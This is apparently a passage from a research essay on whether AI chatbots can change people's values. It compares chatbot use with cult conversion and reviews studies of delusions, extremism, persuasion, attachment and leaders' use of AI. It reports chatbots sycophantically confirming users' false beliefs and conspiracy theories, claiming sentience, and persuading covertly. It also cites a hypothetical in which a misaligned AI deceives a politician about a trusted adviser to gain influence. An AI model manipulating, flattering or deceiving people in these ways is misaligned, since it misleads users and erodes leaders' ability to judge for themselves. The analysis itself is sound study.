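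Severe potential for each kind of harm appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily.

The rates are per conversation, not per person. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those on software. The rate was also higher among users who were distressed or emotionally attached to the chatbot. A fairly small group of people may therefore account for many of these conversations. If severe conversations were instead spread at random, someone who has five conversations a day, or about 1,800 a year, would have more than one severe conversation a year.

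Sharma and colleagues define values much as psychologists do. The conversations closest to a change of deep values are those in which users left moral judgements to the chatbot. Users typically asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and accepted the verdict. More rarely, users called the chatbot "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. This resembles the obedience of Zablocki's deployable agents, although some of it was sexual or other role-play.

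Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user had actually made value judgements that were not their own, but their method could detect one only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation. A user whose deep values had changed would probably see their old life as the mistake, as other converts do, and thank the chatbot. The change might also take months of separate conversations. We can therefore infer very little from this finding about how often values change.

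False beliefs were easier to detect because some users announced them or acted on them. In 0.048% of conversations, a user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, and most of these users gave no sign of doubting it later. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators.

Users often did much to develop these beliefs themselves. In the most common pattern, a user asked the chatbot to confirm a suspicion, received confirmation and built a larger belief on it. The chatbot seldom made up false information. Users also gave higher approval ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Companies use such ratings to train their models, so they risk training the models to produce more of these conversations.

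In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) simulated this process with two copies of a small OpenAI model, one playing a person with some degree of paranoia about an event at work and the other playing the chatbot. Over 300 conversations, each side's paranoia increased the other's. No human took part, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so the simulation shows that such a feedback loop is possible but not how often one forms. The researchers expect isolated people to be at greater risk because they tend to talk to chatbots more and have fewer people to check their ideas with. Galanter's comparison of guests at Unification Church workshops is consistent with this expectation.

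### How chatbots answer extremists

Delusions are usually private, whereas extremist beliefs also include judgments about whom to value and whom to despise. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) tested ten chatbots in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism. Analysts posed as users who were curious about antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants, already held such views, or wanted to act on them. The analysts scored 1,800 responses for risk, from 1 (none) to 5 (critical).

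One of the ten, a chatbot called Arya from the fringe social network Gab, averaged 4.2, far above the other nine. Among those nine, about one response in 30 was high-risk. Their average rose from 1.6 at the first message to 2.1 at the tenth, where 2 means low risk. They did not become noticeably firmer when the user seemed closer to violence. When they went wrong, they were more likely to confirm a conspiracy theory than to urge anyone to attack.

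The three companion chatbots averaged 2.0, compared with 1.5 for the mainstream general-purpose ones. Nomi, a companion chatbot, changed most over a conversation, and sometimes rejected a hateful claim at first but adopted it by the tenth message. C.G. used Megan Phelps-Roper's trust to question her beliefs, whereas Nomi gradually adopted the user's beliefs.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the companions, because the analysts had set them up as loyal, judgement-free and "edgy" friends, which may have encouraged them to agree. One of the three, Character.ai, also scored better than Google's Gemini or Meta's general-purpose chatbot. The rise in risk partly reflects the analysts' persistence, since they adapted their later messages to probe any weakness they noticed, though a real user with a grievance might be just as persistent.

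Claude was the only model that consistently calmed the conversation. Its replies identified where the user's questions were heading, challenged the framing and encouraged the user to talk to people they trusted. Its score averaged 1.1 and did not rise between the first message and the last. Other companies' models could presumably be made to do the same, so chatbots do not inevitably give way to users.

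### Advice on changing religion

In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) told 20 chatbot models that a user had belonged to one religion for life and now felt drawn to another, and asked for the model's thoughts. The prompts drew on 14 outlooks, including atheism and agnosticism, which gave 182 possible moves. Another model rated each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its ratings were close to those of six human raters.

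On average, Anthropic's models discouraged conversion, while all the others encouraged it. A sycophantic model would be expected to encourage it, since the user had already expressed an interest in converting. But every model also treated some religions differently from others, which sycophancy alone would not explain. Taken together, the models most favoured joining over leaving for Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and least for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism.

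Some of these differences may be reasonable, and Israelsen and colleagues accept that they are not necessarily bias. For example, when a Jewish user considered becoming a Jehovah's Witness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned that former members reported that leaving was very hard on them psychologically, which is useful to know before joining. But two people with the same doubts could, without knowing it, receive opposite advice because they used different companies' products.

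The models answered a single question with no earlier conversation, and nobody measured whether their answers affected anyone. Many answers suggested reading scripture, attending a service or talking to a religious leader. People who followed this advice would meet believers and might form the kind of bond that brought others into the Unification Church and Nichiren Shoshu. A chatbot could then contribute to a conversion in which believers did most of the persuading.

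### The user's own story

Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, argues that delusions like Chail's develop through the interaction between the person and the chatbot. The person uses the chatbot as a notebook to store and work out ideas, but also responds to it as a companion whose agreement makes those ideas seem real. People often check their sense of reality against others, for example by asking whether they hear a strange noise too. A chatbot can seem to provide this confirmation even to a user who knows it is not a person.

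Other people can also reinforce a delusion, and members of a cult do so constantly. But even they have their own perspective and contact with the world, Osler told Nautilus, whereas in a conversation with a chatbot the user is always at the centre. A chatbot also has to accept much of what users tell it about their lives. If someone mentions being nervous about tomorrow's presentation, it cannot check whether there is a presentation, and questioning the claim would annoy the user.

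A cult recruits people to an existing doctrine, but a chatbot usually has none and elaborates on whatever story the user brings. It does not ask users to hand over their wages or find more converts. If a user begins to doubt the story, the chatbot, unlike a committed believer, may agree with the doubts too, because chatbots often back down when challenged.

In some cases, though, the chatbot seems to have supplied part of the story. All 19 users in the study of chat logs discussed awakening, consciousness or similar themes with their chatbots, and AI sentience was a main theme in about half the logs. The users may all have picked up these ideas elsewhere, but the chatbots' frequent claims to be sentient probably contributed. One user began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

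Strengthening a person's existing beliefs can count as conversion under Snow and Machalek's broader definition if it moves a marginal outlook to the centre of the person's life. Someone who has always been a little proud of their nation, or a little suspicious of a minority, could change in this way without adopting an unfamiliar idea. A chatbot that kept agreeing with them could plausibly contribute to this change, although none of these studies followed users long enough to observe it.

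Gab's Arya comes closer to a recruiter. It gave answers in line with white Christian nationalism whatever the topic, and often added conspiracy theories that the analysts had not asked about. Its answers were most extreme with users who were merely curious. A company can evidently give a chatbot a doctrine, but Dukić and colleagues tested Arya only on their own analysts, so they could not find out whether anyone would come to believe that doctrine.

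## Trials of whether conversation with an AI changes values

Experiments that randomly assign people to have a conversation can show whether it changes them, unlike chat logs and court cases. Around 1970, Milton Rokeach ran such experiments on values. He reported that one session of less than an hour, in which students saw a conflict among their values, changed how they ranked their values and how they behaved for more than a year. Researchers have since run much larger trials with AI systems, but these have mostly measured attitudes, moral judgements and feelings about the AI.

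### Rokeach's experiments at Michigan State

Students at Michigan State University ranked Rokeach's 18 terminal values. Some then saw a table showing that earlier students had, on average, ranked freedom first and equality eleventh. The experimenter suggested that students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's. A second table showed that supporters of civil rights demonstrations ranked equality far higher than opponents did. The students who saw the tables then compared them with their own rankings. A control group ranked the values but saw no tables.

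Nobody told the students to change anything. Rokeach expected students who thought of themselves as fair-minded, but had ranked equality near the bottom, to feel dissatisfied with themselves and move it up. Fifteen to 17 months later, the students who had seen the tables ranked equality about 2.7 places higher than before, compared with about 0.3 places higher in the control group.

Rokeach also measured the students' behavior. Some months after the session, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, wrote inviting them to join for a dollar, and it wrote again a year later. The letters did not mention the experiment. A dollar is a small sacrifice, but most experiments on values require none. Of 366 students, 69 responded, and 51 of those had seen the tables.

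These results have other possible explanations. The tables made it fairly obvious which ranking the experimenter admired, so some students may have just given the approved answer, although this explains the replies to the NAACP less well. The session also combined several influences: the opinions of other students, an authority's interpretation of them, and the apparent inconsistency. McLellan later ran an experiment with 300 students to find out how much the type of information mattered (*Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*).

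The broader theory that people change to remove an inconsistency has mixed support. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes how many laboratories repeated a classic experiment in which students write an essay in favour of higher tuition fees. Students who wrote it changed their attitudes more than those who wrote a neutral essay. But students who were given a choice about writing it changed no more than students who were not, although the theory predicts they would. The experiment did not use Rokeach's method, so it casts more doubt on his explanation than on his results.

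Even if the results are sound, the students already held the value that Rokeach got them to rank a few places higher, and many people around them in the late 1960s would have praised the change. The experiments do not show whether a similar session could lead anyone to value something they had despised.

### Moral judgements after five minutes with a chatbot

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller experiment that tested whether an AI could change moral judgements. The participants were 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong, 47 of whom took part again two weeks later.

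Each participant read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they spent five minutes talking to a chatbot. For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the rating without telling the participant it was doing so. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. The participant then rated the scenario again.

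The chatbot tried to make participants more lenient if their first rating was above 5 and stricter if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot chose a direction at random. The table gives the average ratings.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
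| Talked about something else (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Ratings moved in both directions and had not moved back after two weeks. The chatbot had only a weak and inconsistent effect on participants' ratings of how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved.

The experiment shows only that participants changed their judgements of the cases they had discussed, though Teng and colleagues describe this as a change in core moral values. The chatbot argued for leniency by raising considerations such as the wrongdoer's motives, the pressure they were under and whether the harm could be undone. After thinking about these, someone could reasonably judge the manager less harshly while valuing fairness as much as before.

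People also had no firm view on the scenarios. The researchers had chosen them because an earlier group found them moderately immoral, and that group's average confidence in its ratings was between 3.6 and 5.5 on a nine-point scale. This choice left room for ratings to move either way, but it makes the experiment a poor test of deep values.

A change in a deep value should also affect cases that the chatbot never mentioned. On average, ratings of the undiscussed scenarios barely changed. But the same participant might have become stricter about one discussed case and more lenient about another, so there was no reason to expect the other ratings to move in a particular direction. A better test would push all participants in the same direction, for example towards putting loyalty to relatives above fairness. Researchers could then ask about new cases and about what participants would sacrifice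 for that value.

Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice the persuasion, because they found the persuasive chatbot and the harmless one about equally likeable and convincing. But people can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like the person making it. Asking participants directly whether they had noticed would have been better.

### How much was regression to the mean?

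Any single rating is partly noise. A person who would usually rate a scenario 6 may rate it 8 one afternoon, and will probably rate it lower next time whatever happens in between. This is called regression to the mean. The chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was high and for strictness when it was low, so regression to the mean would look like successful persuasion. The average for the undiscussed scenarios cannot reveal the problem, because high ratings tend to fall, low ratings tend to rise, and the two changes cancel out.

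Teng and colleagues therefore split the undiscussed scenarios into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly over the five minutes, but ratings of the discussed scenarios did, so the immediate effect is probably real.

The result after two weeks is less secure. Over those weeks, ratings of undiscussed scenarios that had started above 5 fell significantly, and ratings of those that had started below 5 rose slightly. Ratings of the discussed scenarios stayed roughly where the conversation had left them, which Teng and colleagues take as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the undiscussed ratings were moving toward the discussed ones, so some of the change visible after two weeks would probably have happened without the chatbot. Measuring how much would require comparing discussed and undiscussed scenarios with similar starting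 ratings, from the first rating to the last. Teng and colleagues compared only the two halves of that period. They also say that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those given just after the conversation.

### How quickly persuasion fades

Much larger trials of political persuasion have followed people for longer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports trials in which 76,977 British adults talked to AI models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. When the researchers contacted some participants again after a month, 36% of the effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another.

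*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversation, 2,782 of them rated their attitudes again. In this group, the AI models had initially shifted attitudes by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, and 1.9 points of that shift remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

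Suppose a conversation raises someone's support for a policy from 40 to 50. The table shows how much of the 10-point shift would remain at these rates.

| Persuader | Time since the conversation | Share of effect left | Points left out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 2025 experiments | One month | 36–42% | 3.6–4.2 |
| AI, 2026 experiments | Ten months (median) | 14% | 1.4 |
| Humans, 2026 experiments | Ten months (median) | 5% | 0.5 |

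This person's support would be about 44 after a month and a little over 41 after ten months. The second figure is imprecise because the margin of error on the 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3. For a 10-point shift, that means anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.6 points would remain after ten months.

The two rates do not fit a steady decline. If a shift shrank to 39% of its size every month, less than a thousandth of a point would be left after ten months. A steady decline that left 14% after ten months would have left 82% after one. Perhaps most of the effect disappears within weeks and a small remainder lasts much longer. But the experiments used different models, issues and instructions, and different people came back for the follow-ups, so the figures may not be comparable.

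Repeated conversations might sustain a shift. If someone had one conversation a month, each conversation added 10 points, and 40% of the total remained by the next one, the shift would level off at about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 just before it. This assumes that later conversations are as effective as the first, which is doubtful once a person has heard the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

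### What kind of persuasion worked

The AI models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In the 2025 experiments, the most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence. Models told to present a policy as serving values the listener already held did worse than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

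In the 2026 experiments, an AI model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages as long and as fast as a debater's, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. People were about as likely to be persuaded by false claims as by true ones.

All this suggests that the conversations changed people's attitudes by changing their factual beliefs. Their deep values could have stayed the same. Decisions based on false beliefs can still do harm, but better information could correct those beliefs.

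Talking to an AI also changed what people did, at least briefly. In one of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI model gave 21 pence more than a control group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new £1 and detected neither effect.

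Rokeach's students, by contrast, were still ranking equality higher after more than a year. Finding a fault in one's own values may have a more lasting effect than hearing a good case for a policy. Or the weaknesses of his experiments may have made the effect look more durable than it was. An experiment that used both methods on similar people could help settle this.

The human persuaders were all strangers to the people they addressed. Latter-day Saint missionaries had more success when a friend was involved, so an AI model that persuades people better than strangers do might still be less persuasive than a friend.

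### Four weeks with a warmer or colder AI

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether people become attached to an AI that behaves like a friend. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

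A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to add to these lists while the model was working. Adding it made the model joke, confide in the user and claim feelings and experiences of its own. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They used five strengths, from −1 to +1, and each participant talked to the model at one strength throughout. If the researchers had only instructed the model to be friendly, participants could have easily undone this by asking it to behave differently, but the steering vector made that harder.

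In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the four weeks, people with a warm version were 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended and felt 10 points better understood. Sadness at parting rose over the month for everyone, and faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, so participants may have been reacting to the approaching loss of the model more than growing steadily more attached to it. They felt less understood as the month went on. For 23% of participants, sadness at parting grew while enjoyment fell.

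Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth. People liked the warmest version less, perhaps because its claims to have lived a human life put them off. In separate tests, the model also became much more sycophantic as the researchers increased its warmth, so the trial cannot show how much of the attachment came from the model's friendliness and how much from its agreement with users.

Half the participants used a version of the model that could remember earlier conversations. They clearly noticed this, but it had no effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the model, and made it seem only slightly more like a friend. This is surprising because the junior leaders of Nichiren Shoshu were supposed to learn what each newcomer hoped for, which suggests that remembering such details helps with recruitment. Perhaps conversations of ten minutes a day gave the model too little worth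 remembering. Participants also thought warm versions remembered more than cold ones, even when the versions had no memory.

Attachment can also carry over from one chatbot to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, participants' views of the chatbot began to resemble their views of their own companions. The result may not apply to people who have never had an AI companion.

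### Did attached users change their minds?

Participants in the four-week trial did change one belief about the world beyond the experiment. Those who talked to a warm version of the AI ended up more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious and have feelings, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. A single session had no such effect.

This is a belief about facts rather than a value, and most participants still thought that AI was not conscious. Replies from the warm versions also implied that the model had feelings, so people were partly accepting its description of itself. Still, the belief could affect values, because a person who thinks that an AI can suffer may start to count its interests alongside those of people and animals. Kirk and colleagues did not test whether participants would give up anything significant for an AI, but 44% accepted an offer to spend a little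 unpaid time saying goodbye to the model before it was shut down.

Half the participants in the trial discussed British policy with a model that argued for one side, and they rated their support for the policy before and after each conversation. Kirk and colleagues do not report these ratings, so the trial does not show whether political attitudes changed. They are saving their tests of moral persuasion and charitable giving for a separate paper. They have shown that warmth increases attachment, but they have not shown that attached users are easier to persuade.

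A warm manner may not be enough. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested whether warmth, or tailoring replies to the user's context, helped an AI assistant lower people's confidence in experts. Each alone made the assistant less persuasive, and using both made it no more persuasive than using neither. But a friendly tone differs from a bond formed over weeks, and people may well distrust warmth from an assistant they have just met. An experiment could settle the matter by letting people form a bond with an AI before it argues for something they oppose.

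### Less time with other people

A recruit's friends and relatives matter because they might object, so it also matters whether people who use AI companions see less of others. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI.

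People who used the chatbots more intensively at the second survey reported spending less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. The associations were small. People whose use was one standard deviation above average spent about a sixth of a standard deviation less time with others.

The study cannot show that the chatbots displaced human contact, although the researchers suggest they did. Participants chose whether to use Character.AI, and those who were already lonely may have turned to it for company. Losing a job or becoming ill could also reduce someone's contact with other people and leave more time for chatbots. Following people for a year can sometimes show which change came first, but the researchers asked about time spent with people in person only in the second survey, along with current chatbot use, so they could not tell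 whether that time had fallen.

Nearly 63% of participants did not return, which adds to the uncertainty. Many had left the website used for recruitment. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to come back. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had measured, but those who returned may also have differed from those who didn't in ways the study did not measure.

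Hours spent with other people are only a rough measure of outside ties. The newly married student withdrew from the Unification Church because of one person, his wife. Someone could spend far less time with others and still keep the one friend who would object, or spend all day with colleagues and have no such friend.

A randomized trial gives better evidence about how human company feels to AI users. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants in all. In one, researchers randomly assigned people to use no AI or to talk every other day for three weeks to an AI that flattered them, was neutral or challenged them. Flattery from an AI made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. People who feel this way may start to avoid friends who disagree with them, but three weeks is too short to show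 whether they would let a friendship lapse.

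## Which conditions an AI adviser could recreate for a powerful decision-maker

Few, if any, of the people in these trials held power over others. But presidents, ministers and generals use the same kinds of AI system, and some of the questions they have asked are now public. No published evidence shows that an AI adviser has changed a leader's deep values. The conversion cases still let us ask which conditions such a leader would already meet, which an adviser could add, and which would be missing.

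### Leaders who consult AI

On 21 October 2026, President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea posted on X under the heading "I asked Gemini." He wanted the heads of two agencies that investigate and prosecute crimes to attend Cabinet meetings. The opposition objected that the investigators might one day have to investigate the president. According to *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026), Gemini's answer was that the objection contradicted the law, which places both agencies under the president's authority.

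Opposition politicians then asked Gemini their own questions. One asked whether the practice could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality, and Gemini answered that it could make them seem less independent. Another, Na Kyung-won, got a similar answer and accused Lee of obtaining "a biased answer through a biased question." Both sides' answers could be right, because a president may have the legal authority to do something that still looks improper. But each side asked about the point that favoured it and got an answer it could use. Lim (2026) adds in *Stop saying these things about AI* that language models tend to agree with the user unless the user pushes them to object.

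Lee was using Gemini to defend a decision he had already made. He had called for the attendance since January. Park Ji-won (2026) reported in Segye Ilbo that, according to Lee's office, he already believed the argument and had made it at a Cabinet meeting on 13 October.

Other leaders have disclosed less. President Trump told reporters that he used AI but refused to say how, according to *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026). The article also mentions Senator Tommy Tuberville, who asks ChatGPT about subjects such as public health insurance on long drives. In November 2026 a train passenger photographed an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking ChatGPT about a draft speech. The aide reportedly wanted to make it more "emotive", but the suggestions were not used in the final version, according to *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work*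 (New Vision, 2026).

In an earlier British case, Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible for AI, asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts would give him the widest audience. The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice* describes the records showing these questions.

Major General William Taylor, the acting commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, came closest to describing a personal tie to a chatbot when he told DefenseScoop, "Chat and I are really close lately." He also used the chatbot for personal decisions and encouraged his subordinates to do the same, according to Small Wars Journal's *AI is Not a Replacement for Your Staff. Or Your Therapist*. He may have been joking about the closeness, but he evidently considered the chatbot useful for more than logistics.

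The evidence on business executives is much weaker. IBTimes UK's *'ChatGPT Told Him Who To Hire And Fire'* (2026) reports that some managers rely heavily on AI when they hire and fire people. Those decisions matter to employees, but a manager who relies on AI for them gives it far less influence than a chief executive who lets it decide what the company is for.

Most of the recorded questions concern facts, wording or publicity. But the public learned of these cases only because someone volunteered the information, took a photograph or requested the records, so leaders may ask about more personal matters in private.

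### The conditions compared

The table compares the conditions found in the earlier cases with what an AI adviser could do. It separates the evidence that a condition matters for conversion from the evidence about AI, because a condition can be well supported in human groups but untested with AI.

| Condition | Cases that had it | What an AI adviser could do | Evidence that it matters | Evidence about AI |
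|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tension and a turning point | First Unification Church converts, Clare Bronfman, many Buddhist recruits | Find it already present, for example after a lost election | Weak, because many people who did not convert had similar troubles | Weak: distressed users had more potentially harmful conversations, but distress may not have been the cause |
| Affective bond | Unification Church, Nichiren Shoshu, most of Sageman's jihadists, Megan Phelps-Roper, Bronfman, and Park Geun-hye (though no court found that her values changed) | Supply it | Fairly strong | Good for attachment, from a randomized trial; none for changed values |
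| Weak outside ties | Unification Church, Hare Krishna, Amy's yoga movement, converts in Caracas; not Nichiren Shoshu | Find it already present in some leaders, or do without it | Moderate, mainly for groups that society condemns | Weak: heavy users of AI companions spent less time with people, but the order of events is unclear |
| Intensive interaction | Unification Church, Nichiren Shoshu, Phelps-Roper, many online jihadist recruits | Supply it | Fairly strong | Strong that AI can supply the hours; none on what years of them do to values |
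| New identity | Unification Church, Nichiren Shoshu, jihadist groups, NXIVM | Suggest one, but not give it public recognition | Uncertain, because it may be a result of conversion | Weak: some users came to think they were prophets |
| Fellow believers | Unification Church, Nichiren Shoshu, NXIVM, most jihadist recruits | Not provide it, though staff using the same model might stand in | Moderate; Phelps-Roper changed without them | None |
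| Exit cost | Westboro Baptist Church, NXIVM, Amy's yoga movement | Supply some, through attachment and practical reliance | Strong for why people stay, weak for why they convert | Weak: some users refused to give up a chatbot |

Affective bonds and intensive interaction are the conditions with the strongest evidence in the human cases, and an AI system can supply both. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on how an AI system might gain power through human followers, argues that AI has an advantage over cult leaders because a god that answers prayers is easier to believe in. This is plausible, given Amy's devotion to a guru who probably did not know she existed. But an AI's answers can also disappoint, and participants in the four-week trial tired of the warm versions of the model.

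Leaders rarely need an AI adviser's help to reach a turning point, because elections, scandals and wars regularly upset their plans. The adviser is available even on the night of an election defeat, when colleagues may be asleep or looking for other work. But tension and turning points do little to explain who converts, so this availability matters mainly because the leader might form a bond with the adviser at such a moment.

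A new identity is harder for an AI system to provide. Chatbots readily tell users that their ideas are important, but a convert's new identity usually depends on other people's recognition. Amy had to pass examinations to reach the next stage of enlightenment, and NXIVM's members could see who was rising through the company. An AI adviser can call a minister the saviour of the nation, but nobody else has to agree. A head of government is better able than most people to secure that recognition, by rewarding officials who treat the new mission as real.

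Giving up an AI adviser would probably be easier than leaving most groups. Many ministers would presumably find it much easier than Phelps-Roper found giving up her family. They would lose some speed, a record of their past thinking and perhaps a companion. Stopping would be harder if rivals kept using AI and gained an advantage from it, or if it meant admitting that the AI had worked out an important policy.

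An AI adviser also lacks physical control. A comment on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that the cult leader Charles Manson used drugs and power games as well as words. Amy's movement used fasting and lack of sleep. Someone who controls a leader's household could combine similar methods with an AI system, but that person would then be the main danger.

### How many hours of contact

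Participants in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues had 20 conversations of five to ten minutes each, 1.7 to 3.3 hours in total. That was enough to produce measurable attachment to the warm versions of the model.

A leader who consulted an AI system for three hours every day would spend 84 hours with it over four weeks, 25 to 50 times as much contact as in the trial.

A workshop weekend at the Unification Church was far more intensive than the trial. If a guest was awake for 30 hours between Friday evening and Sunday afternoon, nearly all of them in the company of members, the leader's four weeks with the AI adviser would take almost as many hours as three workshops. Nichiren Shoshu held discussion meetings on four evenings a week. If each lasted two hours, a member who attended them all spent 32 hours there over four weeks, well under half of the leader's total for the same period.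 In a year, the leader would spend 1,095 hours with the adviser, about as long as 36 workshops.

These totals exaggerate the similarity, because a workshop was organized around a doctrine, while most of a leader's hours would go on summaries, drafts and briefings. If only a tenth of those hours touched on what the government should try to achieve, the leader would have 8.4 hours of such conversation in four weeks. That is still two and a half to five times the length of the trial, but only about a quarter of a workshop. Three hours a day is also an invented figure, and none of the leaders described above is known to use AI that much.

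In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) thought that the main limit on persuasion was contact time, the number of hours someone could spend on one person. An AI companion removes that limit. Friends and partners seem to influence people much more than advertisers do, and Barnes compared the possible effect of an AI companion to that of a charismatic and opinionated spouse, while accepting that good data on the influence of spouses are hard to find. Barnes did not expect AI to find a trick that changes minds in minutes, since people probably evolved to resist manipulation by strangers.

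Barnes also pointed out that persuasion does not have to last if the person returns to the persuader before it wears off. In the large political trials, some of the effect lasted more than a month, so someone who talked to the same system every day would rarely have time to revert to their earlier view. But nobody has tested whether a hundred conversations change a person's view more than ten do.

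### Colleagues who see nothing odd

Greil and Rudy's comparison suggested that respectable groups seldom need to isolate their converts, and an AI adviser used at work would usually seem respectable too. A finance minister who starts to talk about efficiency, or an interior minister who starts to talk about security, sounds like others in the same job. Friends therefore have no reason to intervene, even if the minister is coming to value efficiency or security above things that used to matter more.

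This can go only so far before people notice. Most converts to respectable churches moved only a short way from their existing values. If a minister who had always defended elections began to call them a waste of money, a spouse or an old colleague would probably object. To bring about such a change without isolating the minister, the adviser would have to work in small steps, or the people who might object would have to be changing too.

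Staff who use the same model could change together, much as Sageman's groups of friends did. A minister's private office, the officials who write its briefings and the outside experts it consults might rely on one company's model. If the model's answers favoured a particular view of the national interest, the minister would hear that view from several people who seemed to have reached it independently. General Taylor's encouragement to his subordinates shows how easily a commander and staff can share an adviser.

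*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives a hypothetical example in which an AI system tries to convince a politician that a trusted human adviser is disloyal. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent, a think tank publishes a critical report, and constituents write angry emails. All of this evidence leads back to the same AI system, but the politician has no easy way to know that. The essay also notes that governments are adopting AI quickly. In January 2026, for example, the US defence secretary announced that Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network.

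But people who use the same model do not necessarily come to share an outlook. Lee and his opponents all asked Gemini and became more confident in opposite positions. A model that agrees with each user would tend to increase disagreement among a minister's staff. A model could take the place of a group of believers only if it moved all of the staff toward the same views.

People could also gather around the AI system itself. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines several talented people who become attached to a likeable AI and work together on its behalf, for instance to win over a politician who avoids computers. These people would be the fellow believers that an AI adviser lacks. But the commenter admits that young professionals with the necessary skills seem surprisingly resistant to such attachment.

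### Would leaders trust AI because it is useful?

An adviser can also gain influence by being right. Barnes imagined an AI assistant that gives a person correct information whenever they can check it. The person then relies on the assistant for questions they cannot check, trusting it more than human friends on those, and lets it choose and summarize their news.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* applies this to politicians. In its example, a politician ignores an AI system's warning about an infrastructure bill, the state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, and the politician listens to the system from then on. The system later makes a false claim about the politician's human adviser in the same helpful tone it used for hundreds of true claims. It may not need to lie, because it can emphasize some evidence and leave out the rest. Politicians who checked everything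 would work more slowly and might lose to rivals who didn't.

The example assumes an AI system that outperforms people at every job they can do remotely and is trying hard to deceive. The essay argues that such a system could lead a busy politician to believe something false but plausible. It does not claim that the system could make people believe something as absurd as 1 + 1 = 3.

One critic replied that human experts are already in this position. Scientific and military advisers know much more than the ministers they serve, and they often exaggerate the dangers in their own field. These advisers influence decisions, but democracies have survived them, and few people would call them extremely persuasive. On this view, AI becomes a different kind of problem only when events move too fast or are too complicated for leaders to follow, even with the help of advisers who disagree.

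Supporters of the argument answer that an AI system would be both an expert and a personal assistant. A human expert advises a minister on one subject and then leaves, and the minister still reads other people's papers and does most of the thinking. An AI system could also summarize those papers, suggest whom to meet and advise many other officials on the same day.

This answer is somewhat persuasive, but it depends on how much of the work the leader hands over. Park and Bronfman relied on confidants, and technical experts seldom become that close to the people they advise. An AI adviser would be more dangerous than an expert if a leader treated it as both an authority and a friend, and we can learn little about that combination from the record of ordinary experts.

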